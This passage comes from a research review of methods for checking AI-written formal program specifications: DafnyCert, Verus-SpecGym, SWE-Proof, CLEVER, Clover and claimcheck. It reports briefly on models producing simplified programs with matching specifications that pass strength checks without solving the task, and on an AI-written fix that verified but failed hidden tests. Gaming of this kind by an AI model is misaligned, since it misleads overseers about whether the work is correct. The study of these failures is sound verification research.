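All of these scores depend on a sample of wrong programs or wrong outputs. A careless author will usually leave a gap large enough to let some of them pass, but an author who wanted to leave a gap could put it where the sample is unlikely to reach, such as at one particular input. DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues released in November 2026, tries to determine whether a specification has a gap at any input. For each specification, it looks for a *certificate*, a Dafny file that anybody can recheck, showing that the specification is either strong,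 meaning that it allows exactly one output for every admitted input, or weak.

The certificate of strength is a small method called a *harness*. For `Max` it would look roughly like this:

```
method MaxCheck(a1: seq<int>, a2: seq<int>) returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires |a1| > 0 && |a2| > 0
  requires a1 == a2
  ensures  m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Max(a1);
  m2 := Max(a2);
}
```

It calls `Max` twice on equal lists and claims that the results are equal. At first sight this is a silly thing to prove, because a program without any randomness obviously gives the same answer twice. But Dafny ignores the code of a method that another method calls, so all it knows about `m1` and `m2` is that each satisfies the postcondition of `Max`. They might as well have come from two different programs. With precondition P and postcondition Q, Dafny has to prove that for all inputs x and x′ that meet P, and for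 all outputs y and y′,

x = x′ and Q(x, y) and Q(x′, y′) ⇒ y = y′

If this holds, A_S(x), the set of outputs that the specification allows for input x, has at most one member. It has at least one because the certificate also contains a program that Dafny has proved to meet the specification, and that program's output on x is in the set.

With the exact postcondition, the harness for `Max` verifies. `m1` is an item of the list, so it can't be larger than `m2`, and `m2` can't be larger than `m1` for the same reason. With the partial postcondition, `m1` could be 5 and `m2` could be 6 for the same list, so the proof fails.

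An impossible precondition would make the harness verify too, since anything follows from a contradiction. DafnyCert guards against this by adding `assert false` to the end of the harness and running Dafny again. If Dafny can prove that assertion, the assumptions contradict each other and the certificate is worthless. Dafny may still fail to detect a contradiction, and Silva and colleagues assume that the preconditions of the specifications they certify as strong can be met.

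The idea of proving that a specification fully determines the result comes from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026). Its check calls the method once, assumes that an arbitrary value satisfies the specification, and uses Dafny to try to prove that this value equals the method's result. In one example, the method returns the larger of `a` and `b` but guarantees only `max >= a`, and the proof fails because the arbitrary value could be any number from `a` upwards. The proof also fails for some strong specifications, because Dafny has less information about arbitrary values than about values that a method has returned, such as whether an array already existed before the call. DafnyCert avoids this problem by making two real calls, which certified 515 of the 587 strong specifications in the researchers' dataset, compared with 453 for the single call.

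### A second program that also verifies

A failed harness doesn't show that a specification is weak. For example, one strong specification describes a method that adds up neighbouring items of a list. Dafny could prove that two allowed outputs have the same length and the same items, but it didn't prove that they are the same list until the certificate stated this explicitly. Proving weakness therefore requires a second program that Dafny verifies against the same specification, and an admitted input on which the two programs give different outputs. Both outputs satisfy the postcondition, so the specification allows at least two outputs for that input.

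`AddMinimumRungs`, from VeriEquivBench, gets the heights of the rungs of a ladder and the longest step that a climber can take, and should return the smallest number of rungs that someone has to add so that the climber can get from the floor to the top. Its specification has four preconditions, which require among other things that the heights be positive and increasing. The postcondition is

```
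ensures result >= 0
```

DafnyCert's second program is the single line `result := 0`. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462, since the climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462. The second program returns 0. Dafny accepts both programs against the same specification, which the benchmark had labelled strong.

To find such pairs, DafnyCert translates the original program into Python and draws up to 200 random inputs that meet the precondition. It then makes mutants with MutDafny and runs the ones that verify on the same inputs. Nobody has to sort out the equivalent mutants any more, because they never give a different output and so never lead to a certificate. If the random inputs miss a difference, as `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` does for the mutant of `Max`, the method stays uncertified but doesn't get a wrong label.

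Most weak specifications turned out to be very weak. Silva and colleagues added a mutation that replaces a method's whole body with default values such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, this mutation alone certified 69% of them as weak, while producing less than 1% of the mutants that the full set of mutations would. The exploit model in AlphaVerus looks for the same kind of program but needs a language model to write it.

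### What the validator checks

The maker of a certificate could cheat, for example by changing the specification or by assuming what it ought to prove. DafnyCert passes every certificate to a separate program, the *validator*, which regenerates the standard parts of the certificate from the original benchmark file. Everything outside a few marked regions has to match this copy byte for byte, so the maker can't change the original program, the specification or the final comparison. Inside the regions, the validator forbids assumptions and unproved lemmas. It then runs Dafny's verifier. For a certificate of strength, it also tries the `assert false` test. For a certificate of weakness, it checks that both programs receive the same input, runs them, and confirms that the input meets the precondition and that the outputs differ.

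People still have to trust the validator, Dafny's verifier and the solver behind it. Certificates of weakness also depend on Dafny's compiler, because they involve running the programs. This is much more to trust than Metamath's 300-line proof checker, but anyone relying on a Dafny proof already trusts this software.

Because a certificate can be checked without trusting whoever made it, Silva and colleagues could use an AI to write the ones their tool couldn't complete. The tool left 340 methods uncertified. They completed four certificates by hand and gave the other 336 methods to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which could call the validator and try again. The validator accepted a certificate for all 336, 279 of them at the first attempt, at an average cost of 27 cents each. Most of the strength proofs needed a lemma that Dafny couldn't find by itself. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan,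 an untrusted AI finds the proof that a program meets its specification. Here an untrusted AI found proofs about the specification itself, and a check that took little compute was enough to accept them.

### Relabelling two benchmarks

Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 3,570 of them (91.3%) without help from the agent or a person.

| Benchmark | Methods | Certified strong | Certified weak | Labels that changed |
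|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 | 618 (16.7%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 | 20 (9.2%) |
| Both | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 | 638 (16.3%) |

VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so in a file with several methods, one method can get a label that belongs to another. A fairer comparison uses only files with a single method. Of the 359 specifications in such files that were labelled strong, 252 (70.2%) are weak. The opposite error was much rarer, as 88 of the 1,175 specifications labelled weak are strong.

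The table's 85% rate of weak specifications is mostly a result of how the collection was put together, so it doesn't show how often AI-written specifications are weak in general. VeriEquivBench includes weak specifications on purpose. For each of its problems, which come mostly from the programming site LeetCode, a language model first translated the description into a full "strong" specification, whether or not any program could be verified against it. The model then wrote Dafny code that does verify, with whatever specification that took, and the benchmark offers this "weak" version as a starting point for other models to improve. Silva and colleagues also had to leave out 2,612 methods because Dafny didn't verify them, and these would include many of the more demanding specifications.

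The 70.2% is closer to an error rate, because here the model was supposed to write a complete specification. It still comes from the minority of "strong" specifications that had a verified program, and programs are easiest to verify against specifications that require very little. Some LeetCode problems may also have several right answers. Even so, the figure shows that the "strong" label was very unreliable. The label records which step produced the specification. Zeng and colleagues compared the specifications with the descriptions, using language models and unit tests, but these checks evidently didn't keep weak specifications from being labelled strong. When Silva and colleagues reviewed ten cases in which a "weak" specification was really strong, five of the supposedly strong counterparts had no postcondition at all.

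The certificates can also be used to test the mutation score. For 324 methods that DafnyCert couldn't certify automatically, it used the score instead and called a specification strong only if it killed every mutant. Once the agent and the researchers had completed the certificates, they showed that this rule had done hardly better than chance. Equivalent mutants kept 61 of the 72 strong specifications below 100%, while 21 weak ones reached 100%. A threshold of 83% would have worked far better, but Silva and colleagues could find it only by using the completed certificates. These were the hardest methods in the collection, so the score would presumably do better on ordinary ones. Even there, a score of 100% wouldn't prove that a specification is strong, and a score of 90% could be due to equivalent mutants rather than a fault.

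### Strong specifications of the wrong thing

The technique works only for deterministic programs. If a program may shuffle a list or pick a random key, two different outputs for the same input don't show that two different programs meet the specification. The methods in the two benchmarks are small and self-contained, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder because it changes more shared memory.

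A certificate of weakness isn't always a problem, because some requirements allow several answers. Someone has to look at the two outputs and decide whether both are acceptable. The certificate at least lets them do this without reading any Dafny, since they only have to compare 462 rungs with 0.

For a task with one right answer, a certificate of strength means that the specification allows only one output for each input it admits, so a dishonest author can't hide anything in a loose postcondition. Two hiding places remain. One is the precondition, because a specification that admits few inputs can be strong on those few. Spec-Harness's pre-correctness measure would detect this if a test happened to use one of the excluded inputs, but DafnyCert has no equivalent. The other is the function that the specification describes. Neither part of DafnyCert receives the requirement, so a specification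 that keeps the wrong end of a list gets the same certificate as one that keeps the correct end. For example, DafnyCert certified as strong one specification in Dafny-Synthesis that human annotators had called weak. The annotators were right to mark it down, because a closer look showed that it precisely describes something other than what the task required.

Mutation scores have the same problem, because they are computed as if the program were correct. For example, the faulty absolute value program `r := x` might have the postcondition `r == x`, which copies the program's error. A mutant that repairs the program for negative numbers would still count as wrong, so rejecting it would raise the specification's score.

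Rewarding models for passing a strength check can also produce strong specifications for the wrong program. Zeng and colleagues asked several models to write both the code and the specification for new algorithmic problems, and tested whether each specification pinned down its program. GPT-5 did best, but succeeded on only 2.65% of the problems with four attempts at each. The researchers found that many of the successful programs were simplified versions that didn't solve the problem. A simple program is easy to describe exactly, so the specification matched the code perfectly even though neither matched the request.

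## Testing AI-written specifications against the original request: Verus-SpecGym and SWE-Proof

Labeled examples can test a specification against the requirement, which a strength check does not do. Someone who knows what the program is for labels some inputs as valid or invalid and some outputs as right or wrong, and the specification should agree with every label. Like IronSpec's spec-testing proofs, this method doesn't need a program, so testing can start as soon as the specification exists.

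### Four kinds of error

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) explains what can go wrong with a search task. Given a sorted list and a value `k`, the program must return the first position of `k`, counting from 0, or −1 if `k` isn't in the list.

| Error | Faulty specification | Example that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Requires each item to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` | Covers too few inputs |
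| Precondition too weak | Doesn't require a sorted list | Accepts `[3, 2, 3]` | May fail for a correct program |
| Postcondition too strong | Doesn't allow −1 | Rejects −1 for `k` = 24 in the first list | Fails for a correct program |
| Postcondition too weak | Allows any position of `k` | Accepts 3 for `k` = 20 in the first list, where the answer is 1 | Can succeed for a faulty program |

A faulty program can pass verification only if the precondition is too strong or the postcondition is too weak. A precondition that is too weak or a postcondition that is too strong wastes time, but doesn't lead anyone to trust a faulty program.

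### Running a specification

A Verus specification is a logical formula, and normally nobody can run it. To test one on examples, Agarwal and colleagues turn it into ordinary Rust code. Take the condition for returning −1, which is that no item equals `k`:

```
forall |i| 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] != k
```

The corresponding code is a loop that checks positions 0 to n − 1 and returns "false" if it finds `k`. This works because `i` has a limited range. A formula about every integer would need a loop that never ends.

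Verus already had a feature for this translation, `exec_spec`, but it covered too little of the language for contest problems. Agarwal and colleagues added support for sets, maps and formulas with several variables. They also dropped the proof that the code matches the formula, because that proof can fail even when the code is correct. For each example, their evaluator first tries to prove in Verus that the specification accepts it or that the specification rejects it, and runs the code only if both proofs fail.

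*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* tests a specification by having a language model prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each example, without running anything. This method also works for specifications that can't be executed, but the proofs were hard. Even for specifications written by people, the best model completed the proofs for all the correct outputs in only 30% of the 164 tasks. The top score for AI-written specifications was 28%, so that score probably reflects the difficulty of the proofs as much as the quality of the specifications.

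### Hacks as test cases

The examples in Verus-SpecGym come from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each problem's official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. After a program passes them, other contestants can try to break it with an input of their own, called a *hack*. Codeforces uses one program, the validator, to check whether the hack obeys the problem's rules, and another, the checker, to check whether the attacked program's output is correct. Verus-SpecGym uses invalid hacks as inputs that the precondition should reject, and the wrong outputs produced by successful hacks as outputs that the postcondition should reject.

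These wrong outputs are more realistic than Spec-Harness's, because each came from a program that somebody submitted as a solution. Agarwal and colleagues kept only problems with at least five examples of each kind, and excluded those that need floating-point numbers, which Verus didn't support. The resulting benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 problems, with an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs per problem.

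For each problem, an AI agent receives the description, fixed data types for the input and output, and empty precondition and postcondition functions to fill in. It can edit files, use a command line, run Verus, and read the documentation and the evaluator's source code. It has 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50. One command tests the current draft on three examples, all of them valid inputs or correct outputs. A draft that returned `true` for everything would pass all three, so the agent never gets feedback that its specification is too weak.

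The hidden examples then decide the result. The last four columns give the average share of examples that the specifications handled correctly.

| Model | Passed every test | Valid inputs accepted | Invalid inputs rejected | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 91.0% | 82.6% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
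| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 70.5% | 67.1% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 35.0% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 29.7% | 28.8% |

The bottom three rows mostly measure skill with Verus, because many of their specifications didn't compile and so failed every test. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should have on 76.6% of the problems, but about a quarter of those specifications also accepted something they should have rejected, compared with 13% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The one-sided feedback may have contributed, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't try giving the agents examples to reject.

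Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification, all with one right output per input, and asked it for a Python program instead. It solved 153 of them. The model was also inconsistent across three runs of the full benchmark, writing a passing specification at least once for 75.6% of problems but all three times for only 34.8%.

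The researchers estimate that a few dozen examples of each kind would have caught most of the failures that the full set caught, so more hacks of the same kind would add little.

### "Not both even"

In one Codeforces problem, the task is to split a range of whole numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. For the range 3 to 6, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6) work.

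GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that correctly required the pairs to use different numbers from the range and to be the right number of pairs. For the divisor, it wrote this condition on a pair with members `p.a` and `p.b`:

```
p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0
```

`%` gives the remainder after division, so the condition requires at least one number in each pair to be odd. Every correct pair satisfies it, since two even numbers are both divisible by 2. But the condition doesn't exclude common divisors other than 2. Two hacks for the range 3 to 6 had produced the output (4, 5) and (3, 6). The specification accepts this output because 3 is odd, even though both 3 and 6 are divisible by 3.

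Testing the specification on correct outputs could not have exposed the mistake, however many were used, because they all satisfy the condition. A certificate of strength wouldn't have helped either, because the program may list the pairs in any order, so even a faithful specification of this problem allows several outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the hidden examples. They gave GPT-5.3-Codex the problem description, a few official tests and one of its own specifications, and asked it to judge whether the specification was correct. It approved 49 (25.7%) of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed the hidden examples, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. About one in seven of the specifications it approved was wrong. A different model might have judged better, since GPT-5.3-Codex may have repeated some of its own misreadings.

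### Specifications for real bug reports

While contest problems state their rules with unusual care, *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of request that programmers usually get. Its 500 issues, mostly bug reports, are from 12 open-source Python projects. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that also has an official fix for each issue and hidden tests for checking new fixes.

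In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 received only the issue and the project's code, and had to write a specification of the corrected behaviour and a small program that verifies against it. Ma and colleagues ran the experiment with three verification tools: Lean, Velvet (a language inside Lean for ordinary step-by-step programs), and Nagini (which verifies Python). The specification could include *axioms*, unproved statements about existing functions that the new code calls.

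Three language models then audited each specification. They wrote correct and faulty programs to fit it, ran these through the verifier, and tested the axioms on the real functions. The auditors had seen the official fix, the names of the hidden tests and a reference specification. A specification passed if at least two auditors accepted it on all five criteria.

| Criterion | Failed, Nagini | Failed, Velvet | Failed, Lean |
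|---|---|---|---|
| The axioms are true and concern only unchanged code | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| The precondition admits every valid input | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| A correct program can meet the specification | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| No faulty version of the functions it describes can meet it | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| It covers all the behaviour that the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
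| **Passed the whole audit** | **46.0%** | **60.0%** | **61.4%** |

In most failures, the specification left out part of what the issue required, though it usually described its chosen functions well. Ma and colleagues define "faithfulness", their last criterion, more narrowly than Wang and colleagues do. They also use "sound" for a specification that correct programs can meet, which Agarwal and colleagues would call "complete".

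One rejected specification concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a form field for choosing a day, month and year. Its code passes the three numbers to Python's date function, which raises a `ValueError` if they don't form a valid date. The old code caught that error and returned the numbers as text, for example `2017-0-23`. But if someone submitted the year 1234567821345678, the function raised an `OverflowError`, which the code didn't catch, so the request crashed.

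Claude Opus 4.8's specification gives the date function three possible outcomes: 0 for a valid date, 1 for a `ValueError` and 2 for an `OverflowError`. Its postconditions require the result "OK" for outcome 0 and "fallback" for the other two. This rules out the crash, because both errors must lead to the fallback. The specification allows exactly one result for each outcome, but "fallback" is a code number that stands for any text. The official fix returns `0-0-0` after an `OverflowError`, and the form then reports an invalid date. A program that returned `1234567821345678-1-1` would also meet the specification.

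All three auditors accepted the specification on the first four criteria and rejected it on the fifth. The rejection seems right, since the specification doesn't constrain the text the code returns. But the auditors objected specifically that it didn't require `0-0-0`, and they had an advantage in knowing to look for that value. The part of the bug report that Ma and colleagues print describes the crash and doesn't mention `0-0-0`. Some failures in the last row may therefore reflect details that couldn't be learned from the issue.

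In another experiment, the model also had to fix the bug. For the Django issue, it wrote a similar specification, and the proof succeeded on the first attempt. The model then tried its fix on the huge year, got `1234567821345678-1-1`, took this to mean the crash was gone, and submitted the fix, which failed the hidden tests. Verification couldn't have prevented this, because the specification didn't distinguish between the two errors.

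In a full run of this experiment with Nagini, 498 of the 500 submissions verified, and 86.1% of those passed the hidden tests. The same model passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues when it wrote no specification. A proof against the model's own specification was therefore almost no evidence that the fix worked.

A good specification did help. When Ma and colleagues gave the model their reference specifications, it passed the tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of the issues, depending on the tool. When told only which files and functions to change, it passed on 88.2%. However, the AI that wrote the reference specifications had an unfair advantage because it had seen the official fix and the hidden tests, and its specification for the Django issue requires exactly `0-0-0`.

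### Comparing with a hidden reference

Two benchmarks from 2025 instead compare the model's specification with one it can't see. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) contains human-written Lean specifications for 161 HumanEval problems. The model must write its own specification from the problem's description and prove it equivalent to the hidden one. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. The best methods at the time completed every step for one of the 161 problems.

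*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, is less strict. Its evaluation attempts to prove that the two specifications agree and also runs tests on right and wrong examples, so a failed proof alone doesn't rule out a specification. OpenAI's o3 did best, writing acceptable specifications for 52.3% of the tasks.

An equivalence proof covers every input, which no set of examples can do, but it doesn't show that a specification is correct if the reference is wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents work through the CLEVER benchmark and report anything that looked wrong. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Earlier automated tests had flagged only 18 tasks.

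In 15 of the references, people had written "and" where they needed "if ... then". For `Max`, the same mistake would be to require that the list is non-empty *and* the result is its largest item. No program can satisfy this for an empty list, whereas "if the list is non-empty, then the result is its largest item" requires nothing in that case. Another 21 references misread the problem description. These mistakes weren't due to carelessness, since Thakur and colleagues had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it.

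Even a correct reference can make the comparison unfair if the problem description allows a different reading. This was true of 13 more problems, usually because of unusual inputs. Of the 80 problems with a sound reference, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 77 over two runs, but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected their judgments.

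CLEVER's definition of equivalence also has a loophole. It counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet each one on all inputs. Suppose one specification is impossible to meet for empty lists and the other is impossible to meet for lists of length 1. No program meets either on all inputs, so the two count as equivalent, whatever else they require. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

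Newer models do far better on CLEVER than the methods tested in 2025, although they also had better tools and more time. By the benchmark's own rules, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems and GPT-5.4 completed 56. If any defensible specification counts, Claude produced a specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 solvable problems. The newest models probably also beat the Verus-SpecBench results, which date from May 2026. Models now have little trouble with small, clearly described functions, but the SWE-Proof results suggest that they still struggle with vague requests in large projects.

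### Who supplies the examples

A hidden reference is useful for measuring models but not for ordinary work. Anyone who already had a correct formal specification could give it to the agent that writes the program, and wouldn't need a second one.

Verus-SpecGym has this problem too, even though nobody had to write reference specifications for it. The Codeforces validator separates valid inputs from invalid ones, so it serves as a precondition, and the checker separates right outputs from wrong ones, so it serves as a postcondition. Both are ordinary programs written by the people who set the programming problem. Someone who asks an AI for new software usually has no such validator or checker.

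That person can supply a few examples, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* points out that its method needs only examples, a description and a function signature. But people tend to give examples of what they want, which catch specifications that are too strong. Specifications that are too weak are more dangerous, and only an invalid input or a wrong output exposes them.

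For a bug fix, the old program provides at least one wrong output to test a specification against. Ma and colleagues therefore require each of their reference specifications to reject the program as it was before the fix. This is a sensible minimum, but the rejected Django specification met it too. A project's existing tests can also help identify wrong outputs, though they may miss a lot. When Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor search for inputs on which the model's fixes behaved differently from the official ones, the share of issues that counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

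A language model could also write the examples, but one that treats "not both even" as sufficient would label (3, 6) a right answer. Having the model propose borderline cases and a person label them is safer. A person can tell in a few seconds whether 3 and 6 share a divisor greater than 1, without knowing Verus.

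## Translating a specification back into English: Clover and claimcheck

Labelled examples test a specification only on the inputs somebody thought of. A language model could instead compare the whole specification with the requirement. The simplest way is to show a model both and ask whether they agree, but a judge that did this approved about a quarter of the faulty specifications in Verus-SpecGym.

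Amster and colleagues think a model that has just read a requirement such as "sort this list" is biased toward interpreting the specification as a description of sorting, and may overlook what is missing. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the check between two models. The *translator* receives the specification without the requirement and describes in English what the specification guarantees. The *judge* then checks whether this description and the requirement express the same guarantee.

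The translator's step, called *back-translation*, goes in the direction that is easier for models. Amster and colleagues cite a 2022 observation that OpenAI's Codex model translated formal statements from the proof assistant Isabelle into English far more reliably than it translated English into Isabelle.

One of their examples is the specification shown earlier, which should remove the first element of an array but removes the last. The translator wrote that the returned array `c` contains "all elements except the last one". The judge compared this with the requirement and rejected the specification because the two describe removing different elements. DafnyCert couldn't have caught this mistake, because it never receives the requirement.

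The translator's only hint about the requirement was the method's name, `remove_front`. In this case the name suggested the wrong reading, but the translator still described the slice correctly.

### Clover's six checks

An earlier system, Clover, which first appeared in 2023, already used back-translation. It compares a program, its specification and its *docstring*, a short English description that programmers keep with the code (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024). The docstring serves as the requirement. Clover checks each pair in both directions, which makes six checks. One is the usual Dafny proof. In each of the other five, GPT-4 writes one piece from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

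Sun and colleagues tested this on CloverBench, a set of 60 textbook-level Dafny programs. Each has a correct version and four faulty ones, all of which pass Dafny's verifier. The table shows the results for the correct versions and for the versions with a weakened specification, with one attempt per check.

| Check | How Clover compares the result | Correct versions accepted (of 60) | Weakened specifications rejected (of 60) |
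|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny verifies the program | No comparison needed | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4 writes a program from the specification | Runs both programs on five inputs | 53 | 26 |
| GPT-4 writes a specification from the docstring | Dafny tries to prove the two equivalent | 51 | 60 |
| GPT-4 writes a docstring from the specification | GPT-4 compares the texts | 60 | 24 |
| GPT-4 writes a docstring from the program | GPT-4 compares the texts | 58 | 0 |
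| GPT-4 writes a program from the docstring | Runs both programs on five inputs | 49 | 11 |
| **All six together** | | **45** | **60** |

None of the 240 faulty versions passed all six checks. With ten attempts per check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct versions and still accepted no faulty ones. Of 33 Dafny programs that other researchers had written by hand, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 turned out to be faulty.

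Back-translation, the fourth row, contributed less than these totals suggest. It caught only 24 of the 60 weakened specifications. With ten attempts it caught only 13, because a check passes if any attempt passes. GPT-4 usually detected contradictions between two descriptions but often missed omissions, which are the main reason a specification is too weak.

In the check that caught all 60, GPT-4 instead writes a new specification from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the old one. The proof fails if the old specification leaves out a requirement that the new one includes. This check also rejected nine correct versions, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

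### When all three pieces share a mistake

In every faulty version in CloverBench, at least one of the three pieces is correct, so there is a disagreement to find. Sun and colleagues left out versions in which all three pieces are wrong, including those in which all three share the same error. A model that misreads a request and then writes the docstring, specification and program would produce a version with the same error in all three.

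Suppose somebody asks for the average of a list, or 0 if the list is empty, and the model leaves out the empty case. It writes a docstring for the average of a non-empty list, a specification with the precondition `|a| > 0`, and a program that divides by the length. GPT-4 could write any of these from any other, so all six checks should pass, even though the program crashes on an empty list.

The longer version, *Clover* (2023), acknowledges that Clover can't detect an edge case missing from all three pieces. The paper expects this to be very rare and reports no instances of it. But the paper's faulty examples didn't include the problem, and Clover's checks couldn't have revealed it.

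Using the person's original request instead of a docstring written by the model would catch the mistake about the empty list, provided the checking model reads the request correctly. An appendix to *Clover* shows how much depends on that. It derives an upper limit on the probability that a single check accepts two pieces that don't match:

u·p·(1 − c) + (1 − p)·(1 − c) + c

Here c is the probability that the model's usual reading of one piece matches the other piece even though the two are inconsistent. An upper bound on how often the model produces any particular unusual reading is given by u, and p is the probability that this bound holds. For a perfectly predictable model, p is 1 and u is 0, which leaves c. Repeating the check doesn't reduce c, because the model misreads the text the same way each time. Sun and colleagues assume that c is close to zero, which is harder to justify when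 the same model, or a similar one, wrote the specification.

A method that never compares its result with the original text is even more vulnerable. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translated 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. If the first translation drops a condition, the English text and the second logical version will lack it too, and the solver will report that the two logical versions are equivalent.

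In a separate check, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the original rules with their back-translations. Across all their experiments combined, it flagged a change of meaning in 16.2% of the rules that had passed the solver's check and 28.7% of those that had not. The model is unreliable on legal text, so these percentages aren't error rates, but passing the solver's check didn't guarantee that a rule had kept its meaning.

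### A benchmark with harmless edits

Amster and colleagues collected 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement to measure how well models detect a mismatch between the two. Of these, 362 are Dafny specifications based on CloverBench. The others are theorem statements based on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. There are 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. A theorem statement can misstate a requirement in much the same way as a Dafny specification, although it doesn't describe a program.

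Researchers usually create faulty pairs by damaging correct ones. A judge could then score well just by rejecting whatever looks edited. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 statements rewritten without changing their meaning, which make up more than half of the 1,854 faithful pairs. One CloverBench program, which swaps two integers, appears in five versions. `X` and `Y` are the inputs, and `x` and `y` are the outputs.

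| Version | Requirement | Specification | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers | `ensures x == Y`, `ensures y == X` | Faithful |
| Harmless rewrite | Swap two integers | `ensures (x == Y) && (y == X)` | Faithful |
| Different requirement | Assign the second integer to the first | Same as the original | Faulty |
| Narrower specification | Swap two integers | Adds `requires X == 0` and `ensures y == 0` | Faulty |
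| Different specification and program | Swap two integers | `ensures x == X`, `ensures y == Y` | Faulty |

A rewrite meant to preserve meaning could accidentally change it. For Dafny and Lean, the researchers kept a rewrite only if the tool proved it equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only general rules of logic that preserve the meaning of any statement, such as adding "and true" or a double negation.

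### What claimcheck gained and lost

The main measure is *macro recall*, the average of the percentage of faithful statements the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty ones it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. For comparison, Sonnet also judged each pair directly, in a single call that allowed only a yes-or-no answer. Because claimcheck's judge gets a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, the researchers also tried giving the direct judge the same hints.

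| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck beat the plain direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the direct judge with hints by 4.2 to 6.0 points. The second comparison better estimates what back-translation adds, since hints alone improved the direct judge by 3 to 5 points.

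Most of that gain came from accepting more faithful statements. This leaves fewer false alarms to investigate, but it doesn't help catch faulty specifications. In Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of faulty specifications, compared with 92.3% for the direct judge with hints. In Isabelle and Rocq the share caught fell by up to 3.3 points, and in Lean it fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, so claimcheck missed nearly three times as many faulty Lean statements.

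Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the verdict is used. If half the Lean statements in a batch are faulty, the published figures imply that about 5.5% of the statements the direct judge with hints accepts would be faulty, compared with about 12% of those claimcheck accepts. For Dafny, the same calculation gives about 6% for claimcheck and 8% for the direct judge. Someone who relies on accepted Lean statements without further review would be better off with the direct judge, despite its lower macro recall.

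Withholding the requirement from the translator seems to matter. When the researchers also gave the translator the requirement, macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the share of faulty statements the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The translator probably began to describe the requirement instead of what the statement guaranteed.

The case for hiding the formal statement from the judge is less clear. Showing it lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points because the judge rejected more of the faithful statements. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, though, judging by the figures, the judge also caught a few more of the faulty ones.

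The hints could have given claimcheck an unfair advantage, since they describe the rewrites used in the benchmark. Removing some of those rewrites from the hints changed macro recall by at most 0.8 points, so any such advantage probably explains little of the result.

### Stronger judges gain less

The researchers also tried three other judges on the variant where the judge sees the formal statement. The table gives macro recall for Lean and Dafny.

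| Judge | Lean, direct with hints | Lean, claimcheck | Dafny, direct with hints | Dafny, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.2 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 72.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
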